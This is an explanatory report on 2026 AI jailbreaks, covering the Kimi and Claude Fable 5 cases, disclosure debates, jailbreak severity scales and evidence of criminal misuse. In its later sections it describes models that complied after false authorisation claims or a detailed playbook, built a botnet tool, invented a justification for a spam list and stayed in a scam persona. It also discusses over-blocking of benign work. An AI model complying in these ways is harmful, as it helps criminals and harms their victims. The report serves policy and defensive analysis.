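Mindgard, which tests the security of AI systems, found in July 2026 that it could jailbreak two of Moonshot's models, Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm. 24 Chasa's *Китайски AI модел е дал инструкции за биологични оръжия и убийства*, a Bulgarian newspaper report based on the BBC's coverage, gives the dates. Mindgard told Moonshot on July 27 and sent more information about a week later. It published its account on September 12, 47 days after the first message. Moonshot asked Mindgard for more detail only after the BBC had contacted Moonshot for comment, and the two companies were in discussions by late September.

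Once jailbroken, the models discussed biological weapons and assassinations and gave unrequested recommendations and further ideas, according to Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations*. Mindgard also said that hackers could use a jailbroken K2.6 to run code and reach the internet. Mindgard did not establish whether any of the advice about weapons or killings would work. The case is therefore good evidence that the guardrails failed and that the report went unanswered for weeks, but weak evidence of how much harm the answers could do. Mindgard sells this kind of testing, so it gains from the publicity.

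Moonshot told Mindgard that its models usually refuse such requests in internal tests. That may well be true, but most models refuse direct requests, so it doesn't answer the finding. FAR.AI later tested Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, and found that it complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% once jailbroken (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*). A developer that tests only with direct requests could honestly believe that its model is safe.

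Mindgard first wrote on July 27, the date by which K3's weights were due to be public, so a prompt fix from Moonshot would have covered only its own service. Breaks in an open-weight model are best found before release, when outside researchers usually can't test the model.

### Secrecy and publication

The case for keeping a universal jailbreak secret is strongest before a fix exists, while others can still copy and use it. The model's answers can be dangerous even after a fix, because a company can block a prompt on its own model but can't make a published recipe harmless. Dance's *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* reports that Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shared transcripts of chatbots discussing biological attacks but held back others that he thought too dangerous.

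Publication can also hurt companies that haven't fixed the same flaw. The old DeepSeek jailbreak worked on the new model because it was public and DeepSeek had not blocked it. If its author had kept it secret, fewer people could have used it.

However, secrecy gives a slow company no reason to hurry. Moonshot got in touch after a journalist called, and xAI's automated reply shows how little a private message can achieve. Secrecy also leaves other developers exposed. If a jailbreak works on models from three companies and an NDA allows the finder to tell only one, the other two companies' models remain vulnerable to anyone who discovers it independently. Someone who can't report a break, or can't talk about it afterwards, may also publish it in frustration or sell it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite critical reactions online to OpenAI's bounty for biological jailbreaks of GPT-5.5, including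 one from a user with relevant interests who thought an NDA was "a lot to ask".

Security researchers settled a similar argument over ordinary software with a limited embargo. Whoever finds a flaw tells the company, waits a few months while the company works on a fix, and then publishes. In the meantime, they can privately warn others who are affected. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want AI companies to adopt this practice, except that full prompts and harmful answers would stay confidential. Researchers could still describe their work in general terms once there was a fix or the embargo had run out. Keeping the dangerous text confidential would address most of Esvelt's worry.

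How long the embargo should last depends on the harm the jailbreak could cause. Several weeks may be reasonable for a jailbreak that helps someone build weapons, if weapons projects are as slow as the ones in Clymer and colleagues' simulation. An embargo that long is harder to justify for a jailbreak that helps someone break into a company in an afternoon, unless the developer can block the jailbreak sooner.

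FAR.AI followed a version of this. It gave the companies the full report before publication, then released counts and prices without attack details. Governments, developers and established researchers can ask for the complete version. A criminal can still learn from the leaderboard which model is weakest, but the harm is probably small, because anyone refused by one model can try the next, and FAR.AI says that some of the building blocks take about fifteen minutes to find online. A hospital choosing a supplier learns more from the ranking than a criminal does, because it has much less time and skill to run such tests itself.

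According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, its members, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, agreed in March 2025 to share information about jailbreaks, threats and dangerous capabilities. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the forum to publish how much its members use the agreement, since they could agree to share information and still share little.

They would eventually hand the job to an independent clearinghouse that would take reports all year, grade them by one standard, warn every affected company and relevant government body at the same time, and publish how long each fix took. Ordinary software has had something close to this since 1988, when the CERT Coordination Center began taking reports of flaws and arranging fixes among the affected companies. In July 2026 researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, an open-source tool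 that sends reports about AI models into the same system. The tool is at an early stage, and companies can choose whether to respond.

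## How the seriousness of a break is judged, and the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, neither companies nor governments had a standard for grading the seriousness of breaks, which a clearinghouse would need. That month, a report of a single jailbreak led the US government to put Claude Fable 5 under export controls, and Anthropic withdrew the model from every customer for almost three weeks. Officials and the company disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was and had no agreed way to judge it.

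### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 on Tuesday, June 9. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, a source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the release several times beforehand and the government did not object.

On Thursday evening Amazon called administration officials and shared a report on how its researchers had got past Fable 5's guardrails. Amazon had commercial reasons to keep the matter quiet, since it is a major investor in Anthropic and sells access to Claude models through its cloud service. At least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

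Accounts of Friday differ, though both may be true. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic described a 1 p.m. call in which the government cited a "national security threat", gave no details, and allowed 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version of the same model for vetted users. At about 5:30 p.m. the White House sent a letter putting the two models under export controls, which limit foreigners' access to sensitive American technology. Users had lost access by about 10 p.m., roughly a day after Amazon's first call.

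Export controls suited this problem badly, because if the jailbreak was dangerous, an American criminal could have used it as easily as a foreign one. The letter barred foreign nationals, including citizens of allied countries living in the United States, which was awkward for a company with many foreign-born staff. It did not bar Americans, who lost access to the models only because Anthropic had no quick way to check anyone's nationality.

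The government approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organizations on June 26 and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30. Anthropic brought Fable 5 back on July 1. For at least two weeks, the shutdown had taken Mythos 5 away from some of the people it was meant to protect, partners who had been using the model for defensive work such as finding flaws before criminals do.

### Two accounts of one report

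Officials believed that the jailbreak had opened up parts of Mythos that threatened national security, and that Anthropic had not taken this seriously. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company was "overly confident". By this account, Anthropic dismissed the report as an isolated case, and the shutdown would not have happened if it had fixed the problem or paused access.

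Anthropic replied that the technique had only got Fable 5 to do routine defensive work, which its classifiers block as a precaution. Anthropic's main evidence is the comparison described earlier, in which weaker models found the same flaws and wrote the same demonstration exploit. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had found flaws by asking the questions an ordinary defender would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report.

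Anthropic has the better evidence about what Amazon's researchers obtained. It named the models it compared, so anyone who has the report can repeat the test. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* also pointed out that existing models could scan code and explain how to exploit what they found. One of the models that matched Fable 5, Kimi K2.7, is open-weight, so no government could have switched it off, and attackers could still get the kind of help in the report throughout the shutdown.

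A jailbreak may unlock more than its first users have shown, though. If testers get past a filter and then find only easy flaws, weaker models will match their results. To learn everything the technique unlocks, someone has to try it on hard problems, such as turning Firefox crashes into working exploits, which Mythos 5 did ten times as often as Opus 4.8. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos-level models. That is probably right, since the company had two weeks to look and worked on the review with the government and Amazon, but its published comparison covers only the flaws in the report.

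Nobody had done that work by June 12. Officials had a warning from a well-informed company that stood to lose from a shutdown, and Anthropic's own statements that the model could cause serious damage without guardrails. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* argues that the government was essentially treating the model as the cyberweapon that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had suggested it was. A short pause was defensible on that information. The 90-minute ultimatum is harder to defend if the Anthropic source's account is accurate, because the company could not check or fix a threat that nobody had described to it.

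Anthropic could probably also have taken the narrower step of passing cybersecurity questions to a weaker model for a few days while it ran tests. Fable 5 already did this with almost every biology question when it launched. People using the model to draft letters or analyse sales figures would not have noticed the change.

It is difficult to judge from outside whether Anthropic was slow, because neither side has said when it first saw Amazon's findings. The company says that in the month before launch it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its guardrails. This partly answers the charge that it did not take the release seriously, but has no bearing on how quickly it reacted to the report.

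### What outsiders can check

Amazon told Axios that it does not share the details of its discussions with governments. The officials who called the jailbreak a threat spoke anonymously, and the other companies that contacted them have not been named. Techzine agreed with Anthropic that the break was minor at most, but admitted that it knew very little about the specifics. Moussouris, a respected specialist with no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic, does know the specifics, though Anthropic chose to show her the report.

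Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, examined Fable 5's guardrails before and after the repair. Anthropic says they agreed that the guardrails were "extraordinarily strong". If that is a fair summary, the government's own testers came to think well of the guardrails that had alarmed the White House. Published test results would make it possible to check Anthropic's account.

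The affair changed what companies expect from the government. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CyberScoop. An official told Axios that any model at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration, and a person familiar with the matter called this "a de-facto licensing regime". OpenAI then withheld its GPT-5.6 models from the public and planned a staggered release, a decision Techzine attributes to the Fable episode.

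Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the restrictions but criticized "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". The timing supports that criticism, because the White House sent its letter ten days after President Trump issued his executive order on advanced AI and security. According to CyberScoop, that order had supposedly settled the government's voluntary testing arrangements with AI companies.

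### What the repair did and what it cost

Anthropic trained a new classifier to get Fable 5 back on sale. It recognizes the behaviour in Amazon's report and blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. When it does, the user is told about the block and gets an answer from Opus 4.8 instead. In the remaining cases, the company says, the model may give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

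CyberScoop gave the figure as 99.9%, a difference that matters if someone can keep trying. If attempts are independent, 100 of them have a 63% chance of at least one success when 1% get through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), and about a 10% chance when 0.1% do. In practice, Anthropic's monitoring might well also detect a hundred blocked requests from one account.

Neither figure applies to techniques that the classifier was not trained on. The evidence about those comes from wider testing. For example, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports a July search that found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

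The repair also caused more false positives during ordinary coding and debugging, which Anthropic acknowledged without giving a number. Even a small increase can affect many people, because honest programmers vastly outnumber attackers. Suppose, with invented figures, that Fable 5 receives a million coding requests in a day and that 100 of them use Amazon's technique with bad intentions. The new classifier would stop at least 99 of those. If it also stopped one in every 200 harmless requests that the old classifier would have allowed, about 5,000 honest requests would go to the weaker model, or roughly 50 for every attack stopped.

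Whether a ratio of 50 to one is worthwhile depends on what the attackers would have gained, which by Anthropic's own account was almost nothing. Honest users also lose little each time, because Opus 4.8 answers instead and can usually debug code well. Still, the company inconvenienced its customers to block something it considered nearly harmless, most likely because it needed the government to lift the controls. Some security professionals had already complained that Fable 5 blocked much of their routine defensive work, and CyberScoop expected the fix to make this worse.

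### How wide a safety margin should be

The requests that the repair now catches fall mostly inside Anthropic's safety margin of probably harmless requests. This margin exists because a classifier can only estimate how likely a request is to be dangerous, so the company has to choose how high that estimate must be before it blocks the request.

Some simple algebra shows why that level can be very low. Let *p* be the probability that a request is dangerous, *H* the harm from answering a dangerous request, and *C* the cost of blocking a harmless one. Answering costs *pH* on average, and blocking costs (1 − *p*)*C*. Blocking is therefore the better choice when

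*p* > *C* ÷ (*C* + *H*)

If a needless block costs a user $1 in lost time and a dangerous answer does $100 of harm on average, the company should block any request with more than about a 1% chance of being dangerous. If the dangerous answer does $10,000 of harm, the cut-off falls to about 0.01%, so the company should block even requests that are 99.9% likely to be innocent. These figures are invented, and Anthropic has not published such a rule, but it reasoned similarly when it set Fable 5's margin much wider than any earlier model's because Fable 5 could do more damage.

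*H* also falls to zero if a free model gives the same answer. Anthropic built this into its cybersecurity policy in early July, when it published four categories of request.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
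| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, patching, analysing logs, studying how malware works | Allow, although some false positives will occur |

Finding a flaw appears in two rows, and which row applies depends on what other companies' models can do. As those models improve, many tools will be able to find flaws that only Fable 5 could find in June, and the case for blocking the search for them disappears.

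A wide margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, since a minor one only unlocks requests within the margin. Anthropic classed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported up to June 30 as minor. But a wider margin also means that the model refuses more harmless requests, which makes it easier to announce a "jailbreak" that endangers nobody. Amazon's report could cause alarm partly because Fable 5 refused work that other models did on request.

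The margin was widest in biology. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with nearly every biology question blocked, because the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. The company had concluded that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. Harmless and harmful work are also particularly hard to tell apart in biology. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the germ it protects against, and the developers of captopril, a common drug for high blood pressure, started from components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

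On August 7 Anthropic narrowed the margin. It rewrote the classifier's rules for what counts as dangerous, described the harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Fable 5 now answers far more questions about symptoms, lab results and coursework. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, now Opus 5, so professional biologists and drug developers cannot yet do their work with Fable 5. Anthropic has a separate programme that checks life scientists' credentials and gives them models with looser biology guardrails.

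A company can reduce false positives by raising the threshold for blocking or by improving the classifier. Raising the threshold alone also lets more dangerous requests through. A classifier that has learned to tell a question about a blood test from a question about a toxin can block fewer of the first without admitting more of the second. Anthropic describes the August change mainly as an improvement to the classifier, and says it checked that the new version would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. It did not say how often the new version misses such requests compared with the old one, so it is unclear whether the change also let more of them through.

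### A scale from 0 to 4

Members of the Frontier Model Forum publish policies that set thresholds for a model's abilities, and a model that crosses one needs extra guardrails. These thresholds classify whole models rather than individual breaks. In June, Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a way to classify individual breaks, and in early July it published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

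The level comes from scores on four measures.

| Measure | What earns a low score | What earns a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing that existing tools can't provide | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single flaw | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try with little skill |
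| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential | It is already public |

A reviewer first scores capability gain. If that score is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however easy or famous it is. Otherwise the reviewer adds the four scores, and the total gives a provisional level. Reviewers may raise that level but never lower it. They may raise it, for example, because the jailbreak produced one especially dangerous result, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software, or because the weakness will take a long time to fix.

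Capability gain depends on whether the model's output would help someone who already knows how to hack. Ease of weaponization depends on the prompting skill required, so a jailbreak that takes great patience with chatbots could still help an expert hacker a lot. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because an attacker who needs expertise to pick the two good answers out of twenty must already have the knowledge the model was supposed to provide.

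Adding the scores is consistent with the earlier expected-harm formula, which multiplied its terms, if each score is roughly a logarithm, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. If each point stands for a threefold increase in risk, for example, a jailbreak with two more points is nine times as dangerous, whichever measure the points come from. This also explains the special treatment of capability gain. A gain of zero makes the whole product zero, but zero has no logarithm, so a scale that adds needs a separate rule for that case. Anthropic does not set out this derivation, though it calls the scale "logarithmic in spirit".

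The scoring fits the formula only loosely. Ease and discoverability stand in for how many attackers will obtain a working break, but no score directly measures the loss per success. That loss affects the rating through the "severe consequences" needed for a top score on capability gain and through the reviewers' power to raise the level.

Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports two of Anthropic's examples of its ratings. Anthropic gives CJS-4 to a publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's refusals across many kinds of attack, and CJS-0 to a jailbreak that yields a database attack of the sort found in common tutorials.

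### The same behaviour at two dates

Anthropic's most instructive example is Log4Shell, a flaw in logging software that many Java programs use. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let an attacker take control of a server by getting it to log a specially written line of text. Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that finds this flaw by itself.

If a jailbroken model had found Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, the capability gain would have been large. Even a technique that worked only on this flaw, and so scored zero for breadth, could have been rated at a high level, because reviewers can raise the level for a new critical flaw in widely used software. Every security scanner can now find Log4Shell, so a jailbroken model that does the same thing today provides no capability gain, and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

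The example shows that a severity score needs a date because it will become outdated. A jailbreak that gave attackers a real advantage in June may give them less of one after Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so a company deciding what to fix first should use the later score.

If Anthropic's comparison is right, Amazon's jailbreak would have scored zero too, and the scoring would have stopped there. Instead, the response was a nationwide order, a worldwide shutdown and a new classifier. An agreed scale might have prevented some of that, but only if someone could have applied it in time. Comparing eight models on the reported flaws takes at least hours, and checking the technique's full reach takes longer. Officials would still have needed a rule for what to do until the score was ready.

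Anthropic has promised such a rule only for the worst cases. It will begin to deploy preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak is in the most severe class, and it is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Its example of that class is a jailbreak that somebody is already using to devastating effect on power grids or banks. Waiting for such an attack would mean acting very late, so it matters a great deal how quickly the company responds to a dangerous jailbreak that nobody has used yet.

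### The Frontier Model Forum's version

By early November the Frontier Model Forum had published its own Jailbreak Rating Framework, also limited to cybersecurity. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the forum will test Version 1.0 on different jailbreaks and take comments until December 21, 2026. The forum advises against relying on the framework until then, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*.

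The four measures survive under slightly different names, and Tom's Hardware finds the two documents "strikingly similar". Several of the details have changed.

| | Anthropic's draft, July 2026 | Forum's Version 1.0, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | Capability gain runs from 0 to 4 | Every measure runs from 0 to 3 |
| Final rating | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Low to critical, from separate ratings for severity and likelihood |
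| Role of capability gain | A zero stops the scoring | Sets both a floor and a ceiling for the rest |
| Top score for capability gain | Expert-level work, or a large speed-up for experts | About what the model could do with no guardrails |
| Top score for breadth | Many targets and kinds of attack | At least two unrelated kinds of attack, with no redesign |

The ceiling is probably the most useful change. Under Anthropic's draft, a secret, hard-to-use jailbreak that gives expert-level help with a few related tasks might score 4 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 5. One that helps only slightly but is fairly easy to use and find might score 1 + 1 + 1 + 2 = 5. Both would get the same provisional level, and reviewers could not lower the second jailbreak's level. With a ceiling, its small capability gain would limit its rating, however widely it circulated.

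Rating severity separately from likelihood follows a lesson from ordinary software security, which Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* uses as a guide. CVSS, the best-known system, rates the severity of a software flaw from 0 to 10. For years many companies patched in order of CVSS score, although criminals exploit only a small minority of flaws and some of the highest-scoring ones are never attacked. Two later systems address this problem. EPSS estimates the chance that someone will exploit a flaw within 30 days, and SSVC uses a few questions to help an organization decide how soon to act. The forum's framework now includes rough equivalents of CVSS and EPSS, but neither it nor Anthropic's draft sets deadlines for repairs.

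The new top score for capability gain makes testing easier in one respect, because a developer can give the same tasks to the jailbroken model and to a copy with its guardrails off, then compare the results. This comparison automatically accounts for the jailbreak tax. Outside researchers can't do this because only the developer normally has the copy without guardrails.

The forum stresses that a score of zero does not mean a break is harmless. Tom's Hardware gives the example of an attack that floods a website with traffic. Criminals can already buy such attacks, so a jailbroken model that provides one adds nothing, and companies should deal with it through their usage policies and ordinary security ratings. The score would rise if the model produced a better attack than criminals can already buy.

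### Who holds the pen

Both schemes leave the scoring to the company whose model has been broken. That company knows its model best but also has the strongest motive to find that a break was minor. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that even FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release, finds that companies dispute how severe its findings are, decide alone when to update their guardrails, and don't guarantee any action. Under a common scale, a developer who claims that a jailbreak gives no capability gain would at least have to name another tool that does the same job, as Anthropic did in June, and whoever found the jailbreak could test the claim.

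Finders have biases too, since a high score brings a bigger reputation and perhaps a bigger reward. One practical check would be to have several people score the same jailbreak independently. Their scores might differ widely, as those of Franco's five AI judges did for the same answers. Techzine objects more broadly that Anthropic is trying to set the rules for the entire industry. The forum's version partly addresses this, though the forum's members are still the companies whose models need rating. Anthropic has called for these rules to become law and apply equally to all developers.

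Under Anthropic's draft, keeping a jailbreak confidential lowers its severity score. A jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps secret gets zero for discoverability, so a company could make a break look less severe by getting its finder to sign a non-disclosure agreement. A secret technique is less likely to reach criminals, but the agreement does not make it any harder for someone else to find. The forum's lowest score, as Tom's Hardware describes it, depends instead on how much computing, special access or equipment the search requires. That is a better basis, and FAR.AI's estimates of the price of a universal jailbreak show that this effort can be measured.

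Both schemes also leave out much of what happens after a break. Kumari reports Microsoft's view that the severity of an incident depends more on its consequences, such as whether someone gained unauthorized access, than on the technique. A prompt injection that makes the hospital clerk's assistant forward patients' letters gives the attacker access to the letters but no new hacking skill. It might score close to zero on capability gain, although the patients would consider it serious. Ordinary security ratings, which start from what an intruder can read or change, probably suit injections better.

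### Does the scale suit biology?

Anthropic and the forum limited their scales to cybersecurity, where capability gain is relatively easy to measure. A tester can run an exploit against a spare machine and know within minutes whether it works. Building a pathogen to check a chatbot's advice would be too dangerous, so developers rely on written tests and small trials with volunteers, like the crop-protection exercise with three teams on each side. These can show that a model gives meaningful help, but they can't reliably separate a score of 1 from a score of 2.

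The moving baseline is a deeper problem. The fall of Log4Shell's score to zero is reassuring because the scanners that removed the attacker's advantage also let defenders find and patch the flaw. If every leading model could help someone make a dangerous virus, defenders would gain no similar protection. In biology, therefore, the score could fall while the danger rose, and a developer who followed the scale would relax its guardrails at the wrong time.

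Breadth also works differently in biology. Under Anthropic's draft, a technique that works on a single flaw scores zero for breadth, which is sensible when one flaw allows only one kind of break-in. A single pathogen could be enough for a catastrophe, but a jailbreak that helps with only one of the many steps in a weapons project is of little use. A biological version of the scale would do better to count how many steps of one project a jailbreak covers than how many kinds of project it could serve.

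*JEF Framework Expansion* (Thal, 2026) presents a rival that does include chemical and biological threats. The Jailbreak Evaluation Framework, from 0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI models, scores each kind of forbidden content from 0 to 100 by how much of it the model reproduced, then combines the scores into a rating from 0 to 10. The rating doesn't depend on comparison with other tools, so it can't drop to zero because every model has become equally dangerous. But it measures how much forbidden material the model produces, not how much an attacker gains. A jailbroken model that recited an old textbook on nerve agents might score very high, even though an attacker could find the same material in a library.

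For a weapon that could kill thousands, underestimating a jailbreak is much worse than overestimating it, and the formula for the safety margin applies again. If *H* is enormous, a reviewer who can't tell whether a biological jailbreak adds a little or a lot should assume a lot. Anthropic does roughly that when it restricts Fable 5's help with virology and toxicology for ordinary users, including the many biologists who only want help with their research.

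## Evidence that people exploit weak guardrails for crime and espionage

Severity scores estimate what someone could do after breaking a model's guardrails. Finding out what people have actually done is harder, because criminals hide their work and usually only the AI company can read what they asked a model. Most of the public evidence comes from hackers who left their logs exposed and from AI companies' reports on customers they have banned. It leaves little doubt that people get past guardrails and use the help to commit crimes, but it is much weaker evidence of how often this happens and how much harm the AI adds.

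### Hackers who left their logs exposed

Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini store the user's prompts on the computer where they run. On August 4, 2026, Talos, Cisco's security research group, published a study of such logs from hackers' machines. The hackers had accidentally exposed the logs online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*. The researchers also recovered instruction files, finished tools and stolen data, so they could often check the results of a request.

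They concluded that guardrails "did not provide much protection", whichever model or product the hackers used. Usually a hacker claimed to have permission, and the model complied. Some said they owned the target, while others said they were taking part in a hacking contest or a bug bounty. A few split a job across several sessions. None of them used anything as elaborate as the encoded questions in most of the jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tested, probably because simpler methods worked.

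One operator who knew little about programming asked for a tool to flood a target with internet traffic, supposedly to test the protection on a home network. The model asked some questions about the target, then built the tool. The operator later complained that bots were not connecting properly, and the bots turned out to be Android TVs. As more devices connected, the model objected more strongly, while the operator insisted that they were only virtual machines. By then the model had finished the basic tool, and the operator seemed to control nearly 2,000 televisions.

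Cisco Talos does not report an attack that used them, and the operator may have controlled many of them before asking for help. The model's late objections also had some effect, since an operator who couldn't maintain the code alone had to argue with the model over every repair. But the case exposes a weakness in any guardrail that infers a user's purpose from the conversation, because the clearest sign of bad intent may come only after the model has given its most useful help.

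In another case the model recognized the problem early but then changed its assessment. The operator wanted to email tens of millions of old addresses to learn which ones still worked. The model called this "phishing-adjacent", partly because the recipients had never signed up. When the operator claimed that they were former users of the operator's website, the model accepted this, concluded that "the ethical question evaporates", and made up a reason why the lists were named after other companies. One list held 20 million records of another company's shoppers. The model already had the evidence against the operator's story, so better judgment would have been enough to reject it.

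A French-speaking hacker used AI to turn public research on React2Shell, a flaw in widely used web software, into a system for stealing passwords and source code. The system collected data from 54 of the 9,180 machines on the hacker's target list. The case is weak evidence about guardrails because the researchers recovered only the hacker's files and no conversations with the model, so it is unclear whether or how often the model objected.

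Some refusals held. When one user asked for a test of a company's systems, the model cited US computer-crime law and asked for a bug bounty page or written permission. A Brazilian user's model refused to run an exploit against a live website without authorization or to build a fake personnel form for stealing passwords. In other conversations, the Brazilian user got help with active attacks after short claims such as "it's my own site". One of those attacks tried about 1.9 million passwords without a successful login.

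Nick Biasini of Cisco told Axios that he had hoped for more protection, but that models are "in a tough spot" because they have to support people who look for flaws for a living. The logs appeared to include one such person, a researcher whose AI-assisted work produced more than 40 findings for a real bug bounty. A model that refused everyone who mentioned a bounty would also refuse this researcher.

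### Lies, jailbreaks and permitted requests

Journalists and companies often call any misuse of a model a jailbreak. The term covers lies as well as tricks, but the two need different fixes. As in the hospital example, a model given false information may respond correctly based on that information, whereas a model that identifies a request as criminal and still helps has failed. Some misuse involves no failure, because the company allows the request.

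In the best-known case of attackers lying to a model, hackers persuaded Claude that they were a cybersecurity firm running defensive tests, according to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss. Anthropic detected the espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 and disclosed it that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), attributing it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The hackers targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude did 80 to 90% of the work on its own.

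That share is Anthropic's estimate, and it measures labour rather than success. Only a few of the roughly 30 attempts gained access, according to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026). But a group that can hand over most of the work can tolerate many failures. The government's hackers told the same lie as the thief in the earlier hospital case, who posed as a tester.

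In the Mexican case in the same article, an unknown hacker falsely told Claude in December 2025 that an attack on Mexico's federal tax authority was part of a bug bounty. Claude objected when the instructions included deleting logs, replying that honest bug hunters document what they do. The hacker stopped arguing and gave Claude a detailed playbook, which got past the guardrails. Anthropic called this a jailbreak. Claude still refused some requests afterwards, but over about a month it executed thousands of commands on government networks.

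Gambit Security, the Israeli startup that found the conversations, said the hacker had stolen 150 gigabytes, including documents related to 195 million taxpayer records. Mexico has about 130 million people, so the figure can't mean one record for each living taxpayer. Mexico's electoral institute said it had found no breach, and the state of Jalisco also denied one. SC Media reports that the tax authority dismissed the claim as well. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Used to Breach Mexican Government Data* (2026) nevertheless classes the case as an incident in which harm occurred. Gambit published its research on the day it announced $61 million in funding.

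The evidence for the jailbreak is good, because Anthropic investigated, banned the accounts and had nothing to gain by admitting to one that never happened. The evidence for the size of the theft is mostly Gambit's own account. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, has tracked related activity as late as June 2026. This makes it more likely that the campaign was real but doesn't confirm what the hacker took.

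OpenAI and Gambit also give different accounts of what ChatGPT did. According to Gambit, the hacker turned to ChatGPT when Claude got stuck, and learned from it how to move through the networks and how likely detection was. OpenAI says its tools refused the requests that broke its rules. Both accounts could be true if the hacker also asked questions that OpenAI's rules allowed.

OpenAI has found many questions of that kind in its own investigations. In February 2026 it described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who wanted to discredit Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi. Infobae's *OpenAI revela los usos indebidos de ChatGPT* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign, but that users later had it polish status reports on the campaign. In October the company banned a Russian group that ran a fake research centre in Latin America. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian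 and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) reports that the group mainly used the model to write internal reports to an unknown superior. OpenAI rated this operation's impact higher than that of any other it had disrupted, although in most cases it did not see the group use ChatGPT to write the propaganda.

Scammers also make largely ordinary requests. Help Net Security's *Fraudsters integrate ChatGPT into global scam campaigns* (2026) describes a fake dating service that targeted men in Indonesia. The scammers used ChatGPT to write advertisements and to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian workers. In internal messages, they claimed to make thousands of dollars a day, which OpenAI could not verify. In August, OpenAI banned accounts tied to a larger group of scams in Poipet, Cambodia, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped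 an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT*.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes a more automated version of the dating scam, run by a Chinese studio whose apps advertised human company but used AI personas for about three quarters of their profiles. Over two weeks in April, more than 4,700 personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, an average of at most 94 each. Claude's instructions looked like those of a legitimate companion app, and no single conversation revealed the deception or the money. But Claude showed poor judgment in a few conversations, some of them with seriously ill or distressed users, where its reasoning identified the harm and it stayed in character anyway.

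| What happened | Example | What would probably help most |
|---|---|---|
| The hacker lied about something the model could not check | Spies posing as a security firm | Checking who the user is before allowing the work |
| The hacker got past a refusal without giving a good reason | The attack on Mexican agencies | Classifiers trained on the technique |
| The rules allowed the request | Status reports on a covert campaign | Investigating whole accounts, since a ban would block ordinary office work |

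A single operation can involve all of these categories, but the table still helps readers interpret headlines. A story headlined "hackers jailbreak chatbot" may describe hackers who told the chatbot a lie that no classifier could have detected.

### What the developers found in 2026

Anthropic's September report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its main hacking cases are much larger than most of those in the Talos logs.

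| Who | Targets | What the AI did | Result, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
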